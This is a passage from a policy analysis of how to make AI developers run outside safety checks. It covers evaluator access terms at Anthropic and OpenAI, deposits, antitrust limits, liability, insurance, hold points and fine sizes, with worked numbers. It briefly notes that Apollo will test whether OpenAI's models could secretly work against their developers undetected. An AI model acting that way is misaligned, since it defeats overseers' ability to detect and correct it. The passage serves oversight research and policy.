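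For the third layer, the four steps don't specify how much an auditor must see, how long the audit must last or whether the public will learn the result. A three-week test through an ordinary user interface and a year inside the company could both count as audits. Gan points out that the Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so its audits could lower risk without slowing the race.

The table applies the three tests to the main commitments.

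| Commitment | Specific trigger | Can outsiders see a breach? | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's regular risk reports | Yes, a report every three to six months | A missing report, yes; a weak one, only after outside review | Reputation |
| Anthropic's promise to delay a model | Weak; depends on its lead and on rivals' safeguards | Rarely | Reputation |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Fairly clear, since access is ongoing | Yes, if METR reports a loss of access | Reputation, plus criticism from METR |
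| OpenAI's pledge of employee-level access | Fairly clear | Partly, by comparing published terms with the pledge | Reputation |
| Endorsements of a slower pace | None | No | Little |
| White House Accord | No set depth of audit | A missing auditor, perhaps; a weak audit, rarely | Reputation |

None of these commitments specifies a penalty for breaking it. The most useful ones make a breach easier to see, and how much easier depends on what evaluators are allowed to examine and publish.

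### The terms for METR at Anthropic and for OpenAI's assessors

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team at Anthropic, announced in October 2026, has six people, who have company equipment and workspace. Besides METR and Accenture, Anthropic uses SecureBio as an evaluator and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which has itself been affected by a failure of a developer's controls.

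*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes the terms of publication. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, without revealing the removed information.

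OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

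| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools roughly on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, according to what each assessment needs |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce; METR's first phase covers one training run |
| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports, and Goodfire will publish findings as its work progresses |
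| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may comment on each redaction | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
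| How it could end | Anthropic would have to withdraw access | OpenAI could let an assessment finish and not arrange another |

Apollo's rule about staff conversations protects OpenAI from reports based on one employee's misunderstanding. It could also keep a true warning out of a report if the only evidence is an engineer's informal remark. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that information was missing.

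The duration of access, shown in the last row of the table, affects how visible a breach would be. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the access Anthropic promised as permanent. But Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority at any time, as Gyges has argued. Open-ended access only means that people would notice if Anthropic ended it. OpenAI can reduce scrutiny more quietly because a four-month project is supposed to end.

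METR's work with Anthropic gives some idea of how these terms work in practice. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the automated AI research part of Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey that revealed little about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the fear that an evaluator that publishes bad news will not be invited back.

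Redaction has been a bigger obstacle. METR later studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British parliament, asked what Anthropic had removed from the report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. The company refused to give the committee the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

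Readers of a redacted report therefore have to trust METR's judgement, including about the redactions. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could read the full version and say whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This would cost less than repeating the assessment, but it wouldn't reveal anything the first evaluator hadn't looked for.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge

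Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose four good evaluators but has not met Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presents its agreements with the evaluators as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, and its announcement doesn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz accepts that the agreements may well satisfy the Accord but suspects that OpenAI is retreating from the stronger pledge.

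OpenAI says that each assessor gets the access its work requires, and that this is a first phase. There are good reasons to start this way. Narrow access exposes fewer secrets, and a company that has recently had security failures may not want to give four outside organisations unrestricted access to its systems. OpenAI's assessors also use quite different methods, which lowers the risk that they all miss the same flaw.

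METR's access at OpenAI is narrower than an employee's because it depends on an agreed question. An employee can notice something odd in a neighbouring project and ask about it, but METR's first assessment covers a single training run that the two organisations chose beforehand. If a problem lies in another run, METR has no automatic right to investigate it. The critics are therefore right about the present terms. Whether OpenAI has broken its pledge or is slowly carrying it out depends on the next phase, and because Altman set no deadline, OpenAI can keep describing the agreements as a beginning.

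Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to a company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

### Money paid in advance and deposits

A developer can make its promise more believable by putting money at risk before it knows whether it will want to skip the check. The simplest way is to pay the evaluator's fee in advance and give up any right to a refund. In the original example, this cuts the gain from skipping B from $8 million to $4 million, which is still enough for the developer to skip it. Paying in advance is enough only when the developer would skip the check to save the fee but not just to avoid the delay.

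A forfeitable deposit can cover the rest. The developer gives money to an outside body, which returns it once an evaluator confirms that the full check took place on time. The deposit has to be larger than the gain from skipping the check divided by the chance that the body discovers a breach. If that chance is 50%, the deposit has to be more than $16 million, or $8 million if the developer has also paid the fee in advance.

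An honest developer gets the deposit back and loses only what the money could have earned elsewhere, about $1.3 million a year on $16 million at an 8% return. The required deposit grows quickly with the cost of delay. If each day of delay cost $20 million instead of $1 million, the developer would gain $274 million by skipping B, and the deposit would have to be more than $548 million.

Other industries already use deposits. Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to post a bond before they start surface mining, and the authorities can use the money to restore the land if the company doesn't. Some states let large companies guarantee the work with their own credit instead, but those guarantees were in doubt when several of the biggest companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI developer's deposit should therefore be in cash or come from a separate guarantor, because a developer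 that goes bankrupt may be unable to honor its own guarantee.

The White House Accord includes no deposit. A developer that offered one would first have to define the check precisely, for example "METR will have this model for 21 days before any employee outside the testing team uses it." A vague promise such as "We will carry out appropriate testing" would lead to long arguments about whether to return the money. The body that holds the deposit shouldn't keep forfeited money, or it would have a reason to find breaches. Even a well-designed deposit may come to look like a fee for skipping the check, which a rich developer would willingly pay.

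### Rivals as inspectors

Rivals have the skill to test a frontier model and a strong reason to find its flaws. In September 2026, Musk called on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to let competitors test their models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). If the companies all inspect one another, each can also see whether the others are keeping their checks. That addresses the main problem in the two-developer example, where each developer kept B only if it was at least 82% sure that the other would.

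In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. The models were already public, so no launch depended on the outcome. The exercise showed that rivals can test each other's models and publish criticism, but it left open whether either would let the other delay a release.

The nuclear industry went further after the Chernobyl disaster, when the world's operators set up an association whose members send staff to review one another's plants. Those operators seldom compete for the same customers, so a reviewer has little to gain from a bad report or from learning the plant's secrets. An AI developer, however, could use an inspection to copy a rival's methods or delay its launch. Two developers could also quietly agree to review each other leniently.

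A neutral evaluator that inspected all the companies would avoid some of these problems. It could tell each developer whether the others had finished an agreed check, without sharing technical details. Rubio-Licht also reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. They also need measurement standards, ways to report failed checks and a duty on the company to fix what they find.

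### What competition law allows

Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally condemn, without weighing the benefits, agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most other agreements by their effects. Customers who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

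Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering, but the court held that companies can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be relying on much the same argument.

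The risk depends on what the developers agree to do. A shared method for testing whether a model helps people make weapons is fairly safe, especially if each company decides for itself when to release. An agreement not to launch before March, or to limit computing power for training, looks much more like a limit on output. Developers that want to keep a check such as B are therefore safer if they agree on the test and let the delay follow from it. A developer that watches its rivals and decides alone to match their safeguards hasn't made an agreement.

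A common standard also has to leave companies free to exceed it. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An agreement among AI developers not to test for longer than three weeks would face the same objection.

Trump's signature on the White House Accord doesn't settle these questions. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval from government officials did not give oil companies antitrust immunity. The AI developers' regular meetings on standards are therefore safest if they keep to testing methods and avoid launch dates and product plans.

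Congress can protect developers by passing an exemption from antitrust law, as it has done for emergencies. In 2020, the US government used the Defense Production Act to give medical suppliers a defence against antitrust claims while they coordinated the supply of protective equipment and other scarce goods. Developers can also jointly ask the government to impose the same check on all of them, because US competition law generally protects companies that lobby together for a rule, even one that would slow them all down.

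## Legal rules on mandatory checks, fees, liability and insurance

A law can bind every developer at once, so none of them has to trust its rivals to keep a promise. It works by changing one or more terms of the skipping condition, under which a developer skips a check if

F + nD > s × r × H + Z

The left side is what the check costs the developer, and the right side is what the developer saves by running it. In the original example, layer B costs the developer $18 million and saves it $10 million. The table shows how strong each kind of rule would have to be, on its own, to make the developer keep B.

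| Kind of rule | Term it changes | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory check with a fine | Expected penalty, Z | From zero to more than $8 million |
| Pooled fund | Fee, F | No change is enough, because the delay alone costs $14 million |
| Liability or compulsory insurance | Developer's share of the harm, s | From 20% to more than 36% |
| Same waiting period for all developers | Delay cost per day, D | From $1 million to less than $0.43 million |
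| Hold point | None; it removes the choice | An inspector with the power to refuse |

### Who must be checked, and by whom

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Fewer laws require anyone outside the company to check these frameworks. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes independent audits as the main feature that sets Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, apart from similar laws in California and New York.

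The FRONTIER Act would create a similar duty across the United States. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it. It relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government approves to assess developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July text, the revised bill doesn't override stronger state laws.

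The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose a systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times as high.

| Rule | Who must be checked | How often | Who chooses the checker | Who pays |
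|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, audit (July text) | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Every year | The developer | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (July text) | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuously | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer |
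| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk | Before release, with exemptions | The developer | Normally the developer |

Kalkar and colleagues say the IVO assessments take place every six months, while the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls them ongoing and says the IVO can access unredacted records at any time. If major models come out every 110 days, a report every six months would miss some releases, so continuous access matters more than the reporting interval.

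All four rules leave the choice of checker to the developer. They make it more expensive to skip an outside check, but developers still have a reason to look for a lenient checker.

The FRONTIER Act's annual audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Federal minimum requirements for frameworks would limit this. In the Act's second check, an IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

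The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion of benefits, and that without layer B it has a 2% chance of shipping with a flaw that would cause $5 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, a tenth of the benefits, so the model passes without B, even though B would cost $18 million and reduce the expected harm by $50 million. This happens because the test doesn't compare the benefit of each additional check with its cost. The more useful a model is, the more checks its developer could drop and still pass. Regulators could correct this when they write the minimum requirements for assessments.

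The EU Code lets a developer do without outside evaluators if it can show that its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exemption is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but its weakness is that a developer offering a low fee and a tight schedule might well find nobody. The exemption would be safer if a regulator could then appoint an evaluator.

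Two newer bills in Congress would give the government more control. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and IVOs would do the assessments. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before employees or the public use them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. It would also let CAISI require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would reduce the advantage of racing.

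### What California's SB 813 became

California's SB 813 became law, although some accounts say it failed. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, shows that the state filed it as Chapter 179 on 9 September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) also lists it as law, after a 67 to 6 Assembly vote on 30 August.

The confusion over whether the bill passed probably comes from how much it changed. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that the Institute for Law & AI republished, reports that the bill failed and describes an early version. Under that version, in a lawsuit over injury or damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators removed that protection and passed the rest in a different form.

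The final law gives a state agency until January 2028 to set up a system for designating IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues point out that no developer has to use an IVO. SB 813 alone therefore changes no term of the skipping condition. It could still make other rules easier to apply, because a hospital's contract or a later law could require an assessment by a designated IVO without having to define who counts as a competent assessor. Connecticut has a pilot programme that can approve up to five IVOs, Virginia is studying the idea, and a bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence.

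### How to collect and spend a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the people who pay for an evaluation from the people who carry it out, without making taxpayers pay. They propose a fund with its own rules for collecting money, choosing qualified IVOs and paying them.

How the fund charges developers affects how much they save by skipping a check. Suppose ten developers make 33 major releases a year in total and each release needs layer B, at $4 million, so the fund needs $132 million a year. If it charges developers $4 million per check, each check they skip still saves them $4 million. If it charges them by their share of the industry's spending, a developer with a 30% share owes $39.6 million however many checks it has, and skipping one saves it nothing in fees.

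The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, divides most of its budget among listed companies in proportion to their market value, and the smallest companies pay nothing. The government's securities regulator approves the budget. The levy is hard to evade, because an auditor may not sign a clean opinion for a company whose payment is overdue. An AI law could copy this rule by barring assessors from approving a model while its developer owes money to the fund.

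But the PCAOB's levy pays only for rechecks, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors. An AI fund that worked the same way would cost much less than one that paid for every assessment. Repeating a random fifth of 33 assessments would mean about seven repeats a year, or roughly $28 million at $4 million each. Developers could keep the assessors they preferred, who would know that someone else might repeat their work.

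Supporters of IVOs see some value in letting developers choose. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, wants a competitive market of verifiers. The AI Frontiers essay criticises the model, but first explains the reasoning behind it, which is that government agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly prefers licensed assessors to technical standards written into law.

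Choice of assessor also has a practical advantage, since a biology specialist and a team that studies deception in AI can't easily replace each other. But the argument from competition depends on what developers reward, and they may reward speed and leniency, as drivers in New York rewarded garages that passed their cars.

The risk of losing a licence can counter that pressure on an assessor. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the government must revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives assessors a strong reason to put unwelcome findings in writing, but it might also encourage them to list many minor warnings so that they can later point to one.

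Lawsuits could have the same effect, but IAPP reports that an earlier draft of the bill, from June, shielded IVOs from liability. Such a shield protects small evaluators from ruinous lawsuits, but it also means that a careless evaluator can lose little besides its licence.

A mixed system could give developers some choice while keeping assessors independent. A developer would name the specialisms it needed, and the fund would randomly assign a licensed assessor who had them. The developer could object only to a conflict of interest. Random assignment and central payment were two of the four changes that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. With very few assessors, though, the fund may have only one or two to draw from.

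Governments could also assess AI systems themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework for American rules. It argues that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry that doesn't yet exist.

### Making developers pay for more of the harm

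Liability raises s, the developer's share of the harm. In most American cases, a victim has to prove that a company was negligent, meaning that it took less care than it reasonably should have. Under a formula from the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Layer B costs $18 million and prevents $50 million of harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent by this test.

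In theory, that is enough to stop any sensible developer from skipping B. A developer that skips it has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of harm and would owe all of it, an expected loss of $100 million. If it runs B, it isn't negligent and owes nothing.

The victims would have to learn that the developer had skipped B, persuade a court that B was a reasonable precaution and show that B would have caught the flaw. Each step is difficult for outsiders, especially when experts disagree about how to test a model. The 20% share in the example allows for cases where victims fail at one of these steps. The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If victims no longer had to prove which check was missing, s could rise well above 36%.

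A developer's wealth still limits s. A developer worth $1 billion can pay at most 20% of a $5 billion loss, whatever a court orders, and even the largest couldn't pay for a disaster that killed millions.

A liability shield that depends on running a check, like the one in the first version of SB 813, gives developers a reason to keep that check. Suppose a law protects a developer from all lawsuits if it runs layer B, and lawsuits are the only way a flaw costs the developer money. Without B, the developer faces a 2% chance of a flaw and an expected loss of $20 million. Running B costs $18 million and removes that loss, so the developer keeps it.

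But the same shield removes the developer's reason to keep layer C, the final check, because the developer would no longer be liable for the flaws that C catches. If it drops C, the 20 flawed models in every 1,000 that B misses will all ship. That 2% rate is the same as before the law, when the developer ran C and skipped B. Connecticut's version carries less risk, because certification helps a company in court without protecting it entirely. The Institute for Security and Technology would avoid a blanket shield, but notes that the framework it reviews states liability as a single principle that somebody still has to turn into a workable standard.

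### Insurers with their own money at stake

The AI Frontiers essay proposes that developers should have to buy liability insurance instead of hiring an IVO. An insurer that covers a dangerous model has to pay for the damage, so its own capital depends on judging the risk well, whereas an IVO that approves such a model may lose a client or its licence.

Suppose a law requires $2 billion of cover, and layer B lowers the chance of a claim from 2% to 1%. B saves the insurer $20 million on average. If the insurer can confirm that the developer ran B, and cuts the premium by the full $20 million, the discount covers B's cost. With only $1 billion of cover, the discount would be $10 million, which is less than B costs. The developer would then skip B unless it expected B to prevent enough of its own uninsured losses to make up the difference.

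Insurers have inspected what they insure since at least 1866, when the Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring and inspecting boilers. American boilers exploded often in the 19th century, so its engineers had many failures to learn from, but AI insurers have no such record for catastrophes. If 33 major releases pass without one, the true risk per release could still be as high as 9%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A fair premium for $2 billion of cover could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to $180 million per release.

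Scarce data could also make a careless insurer hard to detect. If the chance of a claim is 2% per release, an insurer has an 82% chance of covering ten releases without paying a claim. During those years, it could skip inspections, charge less than a careful competitor, and win the competitor's customers. Developers could therefore still choose a lenient assessor. Insurance gives the assessor more to lose, but regulators would have to make sure that it held enough capital to pay claims.

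A dangerous fault in a popular model may also harm every business that uses it in the same week, producing many claims at once. House fires in different cities are mostly unrelated, so an insurer can predict its total claims for the year. Insurers tend to refuse to cover risks that could produce many claims together. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI.

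The American nuclear industry shares losses on this scale. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant buys as much private insurance as the market will provide, now about $500 million. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors have to contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others work.

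A similar arrangement could give AI developers a reason to support checks on their rivals, but it would also let a careless developer share its losses with the others. Suppose the developer at fault pays the first $1 billion of a $5 billion loss, and ten developers, including that one, split the rest equally. The developer at fault then pays $1.4 billion, or 28%, which is below the 36% at which it would keep layer B. For B to be worth keeping, that developer would have to pay about the first $1.45 billion alone.

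### Hold points, resident inspectors and minimum periods

Fines, liability and insurance work by making a developer expect to pay later, whereas a hold point stops work until a named inspector approves it. Builders of nuclear plants use hold points because some mistakes become hard to inspect, such as misplaced steel bars in a wall once concrete covers them.

American nuclear rules provide for hold points throughout construction, where work must stop until an inspector approves it. Many of these inspectors work for the builder or its customer, but the government controls some of the most important hold points. In 2022, the operator of the Vogtle plant in Georgia could not load fuel into a new reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had confirmed that the operator had met nearly 400 criteria.

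The NRC also has resident inspectors, government employees who work full time at each operating plant. They can enter a control room unannounced and notice small changes that a visitor would miss. The NRC limits how long they stay at one site so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Fees from the companies it regulates cover most of its budget, but the NRC chooses, pays and reassigns the inspectors.

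Neither method fully prevents a regulator from postponing a check for commercial reasons. In 2001, the NRC asked certain plants to inspect their reactors for cracks by the end of the year. The operator of Davis-Besse, in Ohio, wanted to wait for a shutdown already planned for the spring, and the NRC agreed to a compromise date in February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's steel lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to contain the pressure. The NRC had no competitors and already had inspectors on site, but its inspector general concluded that a wish to save the operator money had played a large part in the decision to wait.

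The American AI bills would create some of these powers. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators resemble resident inspectors, and its tests before internal use come at the stage when outsiders now see least. The MONITOR Act's approval before release is a hold point. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, IVOs could inspect at any time but couldn't stop anything themselves. An IVO that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a final one.

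The difference between a hold point and an emergency order matters most when the evidence is unclear. A hold point keeps work stopped until the inspector is satisfied, while a system of emergency orders lets work continue until the government acts. If the developer objects to an order, the Secretary has to justify it at a hearing. Tests of frontier models often give mixed results, as the experts' scores for Mythos 5.1 did, so the choice between the two rules would decide many cases.

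Hold points are most valuable before steps that a developer can't undo. If a company publishes a model's weights, people will keep copies even if the company later withdraws them. If it offers the model only through its own servers, it can later add safeguards or withdraw the model, though it can't undo harm already done. A law could therefore require approval before a company releases weights or gives a new model broad powers inside the company, and set lighter rules for small updates.

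A developer could still satisfy a hold point with a hurried test unless the law also sets a minimum period. The EU Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. That is about four weeks, whereas OpenAI reported that no outside evaluator had received more than two to three weeks of continuous access. The period should begin when the evaluator has the final model and all the agreed access. Otherwise, a developer could use up most of it by answering requests slowly.

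A common waiting period also makes waiting cheaper, because rivals have to stop too. If each day of delay costs $0.3 million, the developer keeps a 14-day check without any penalty, but the benefit shrinks as the period gets longer. The fee and delay for a 28-day check would total $12.4 million. Unless the longer test prevented more harm or overlapped with other launch work, the law would still have to set an expected penalty of at least $2.4 million to keep the developer from skipping it.

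Developers will reasonably ask for a limit on how long an evaluator can take. But if a model is approved automatically when time runs out, it could pass the hold point without a finished check because the evaluator was overworked. A fixed deadline for decisions may also make reviewers rush. This may have happened at the FDA, where drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. A safer rule would let the evaluator extend the period for stated reasons, and would refund part of the developer's levy if the delay was the evaluator's fault.

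### How large a fine has to be

Layer B costs the developer $8 million more than it saves. To deter skipping it, a fine has to exceed $32 million ($8 million divided by 25%) if the authorities discover a quarter of skipped checks, or $16 million if they discover half.

A developer can also shorten a check or run it after release, and in the original example both are more profitable than skipping it. The table compares each option with running the full check on time. The chances of discovery are invented, but a shortened check is probably the hardest to detect because it still produces a report.

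| What the developer does | Gain over the full check | Chance of discovery | Smallest fine that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits B | $8 million | 25% | $32 million |
| Runs B in full after release | $9 million | 25% | $36 million |
| Runs a four-day version | $8.5 million | 10% | $85 million |

A law that fined developers only for omitting B would therefore push them towards late and shortened checks. To prevent this, a rule has to specify when the check takes place and how much work it involves, and the fine has to apply to any departure from those requirements. A signed statement from the evaluator, giving its hours, dates and access, would make violations more likely to be discovered, at almost no cost.

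Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, fines for most violations could reach $1 million per violation per day, and both federal and state attorneys general could seek them. Whether that is enough depends on how courts count the days. If skipping a 14-day check counts as a 14-day violation, the maximum is $14 million, less than half of the $32 million needed. If the violation lasts until the developer runs the check, the maximum passes $32 million on the 33rd day. Courts may also impose less than the maximum.

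For a leading developer, even the longer count may produce too small a fine. If each day of delay costs $20 million, skipping B gains the developer $274 million, and with a 25% chance of discovery the fine has to exceed $1.1 billion. A fine of $1 million a day takes three years to reach that amount. The EU's AI Act instead lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the limit is $1.5 billion. The gain from an early launch grows with the size of the business, so a fine based on revenue is more likely to keep up with that gain.

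The required fine also depends on whether rivals comply. If the rival keeps B with probability p, the developer gains $8 million minus p × $9.8 million by skipping B.

| Chance that the rival keeps B | Gain from skipping B | Smallest fine, if 25% of skips are discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $8 million | $32 million |
| 25% | $5.6 million | $22 million |
| 50% | $3.1 million | $12 million |
| 75% | $0.7 million | $3 million |
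| 82% or more | None | None |

Enforcement should therefore be strictest at the beginning, when developers don't yet know whether their rivals will obey. Once nearly everyone complies, a smaller fine would be enough. But the authorities have to keep looking for violations even after they stop finding them, or developers will lose confidence in the rule and the larger fine will be needed again.

### Costs, small companies and foreign rivals

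The cost of an assessment falls most heavily on smaller companies. A developer at the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold, $1 billion over three years, spends about $333 million a year on AI. A $5 million audit would add 1.5% to that, compared with 0.15% at the upper threshold. Many developers below the lower threshold would need no audit. According to a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, tying the rules to spending lets smaller innovators build new technologies instead of dealing with red tape.

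Spending is only a rough guide to danger, however. If AI becomes cheaper to develop, a company below the thresholds could build a model as capable as those the law was written for. The July text lets regulators raise the thresholds but not lower them. That protects small companies from a regulator that wants more power, but the law would cover less of the risk over time unless Congress amended it. A pooled fund would make a lower threshold easier to accept, because small developers could contribute little or nothing and still get an assessment.

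Overlapping laws add costs without necessarily adding safety. Since the revised federal bills leave stronger state laws in place, a developer might have to comply separately with Illinois, federal and EU law. Three audits by different teams might find more flaws than one, but only if the teams used different methods. Reporting the same tests to three governments would add paperwork without finding more flaws. Governments could agree to accept a single assessment if it met the strictest of their standards.

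The shortage of qualified people will also limit any mandate. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire the external safety auditors that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence requires. A deadline only weeks away favours whichever audit firms are available. Regulators face the same shortage. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that a requirement for government testing is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff to keep pace with every frontier release. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July text gave the new regulator no budget, no special hiring powers and very little authority to charge fees, although it would have had to write the main rules within 180 days.

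More time would help, but developers would keep releasing models in the meantime. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, and each leading developer might release about five major models in that period. Legislators could shorten the wait by starting with the few checks that existing evaluators already know how to do and adding others as more people qualify.

Mandatory checks can also turn into paperwork. A developer that has to prove it followed a written framework may fill that framework with steps that are easy to document, such as meetings and signatures. An auditor can confirm all of these without learning whether the model is safe. The July text would at least require developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change to their framework, so readers could see if it was getting weaker. If licensing depended on the flaws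 assessors found in test models instead of on their procedures, assessors would have less reason to settle for paperwork.

Foreign developers are a harder problem because an American law may not change what they do. If a foreign rival keeps selling while domestic developers wait, some customers can switch to it. Suppose it would win a fraction x of the customers a domestic rival would have won. Each day of delay then costs $0.3 million plus x × $0.7 million, and the developer keeps B without a penalty as long as x is below about 18%. The rule would still mostly work without fines if most customers considered the foreign model inferior or couldn't legally buy it, but the law would need fines again if the model were a close substitute.

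Governments can narrow the gap by applying the rule to every model on their market. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer includes those operating in foreign commerce. This approach works for companies that want to keep selling to European or American customers, but it does little about a model whose weights anyone can download from a server abroad, because regulators may find that the developer has no office in their country to inspect or revenue there to fine.
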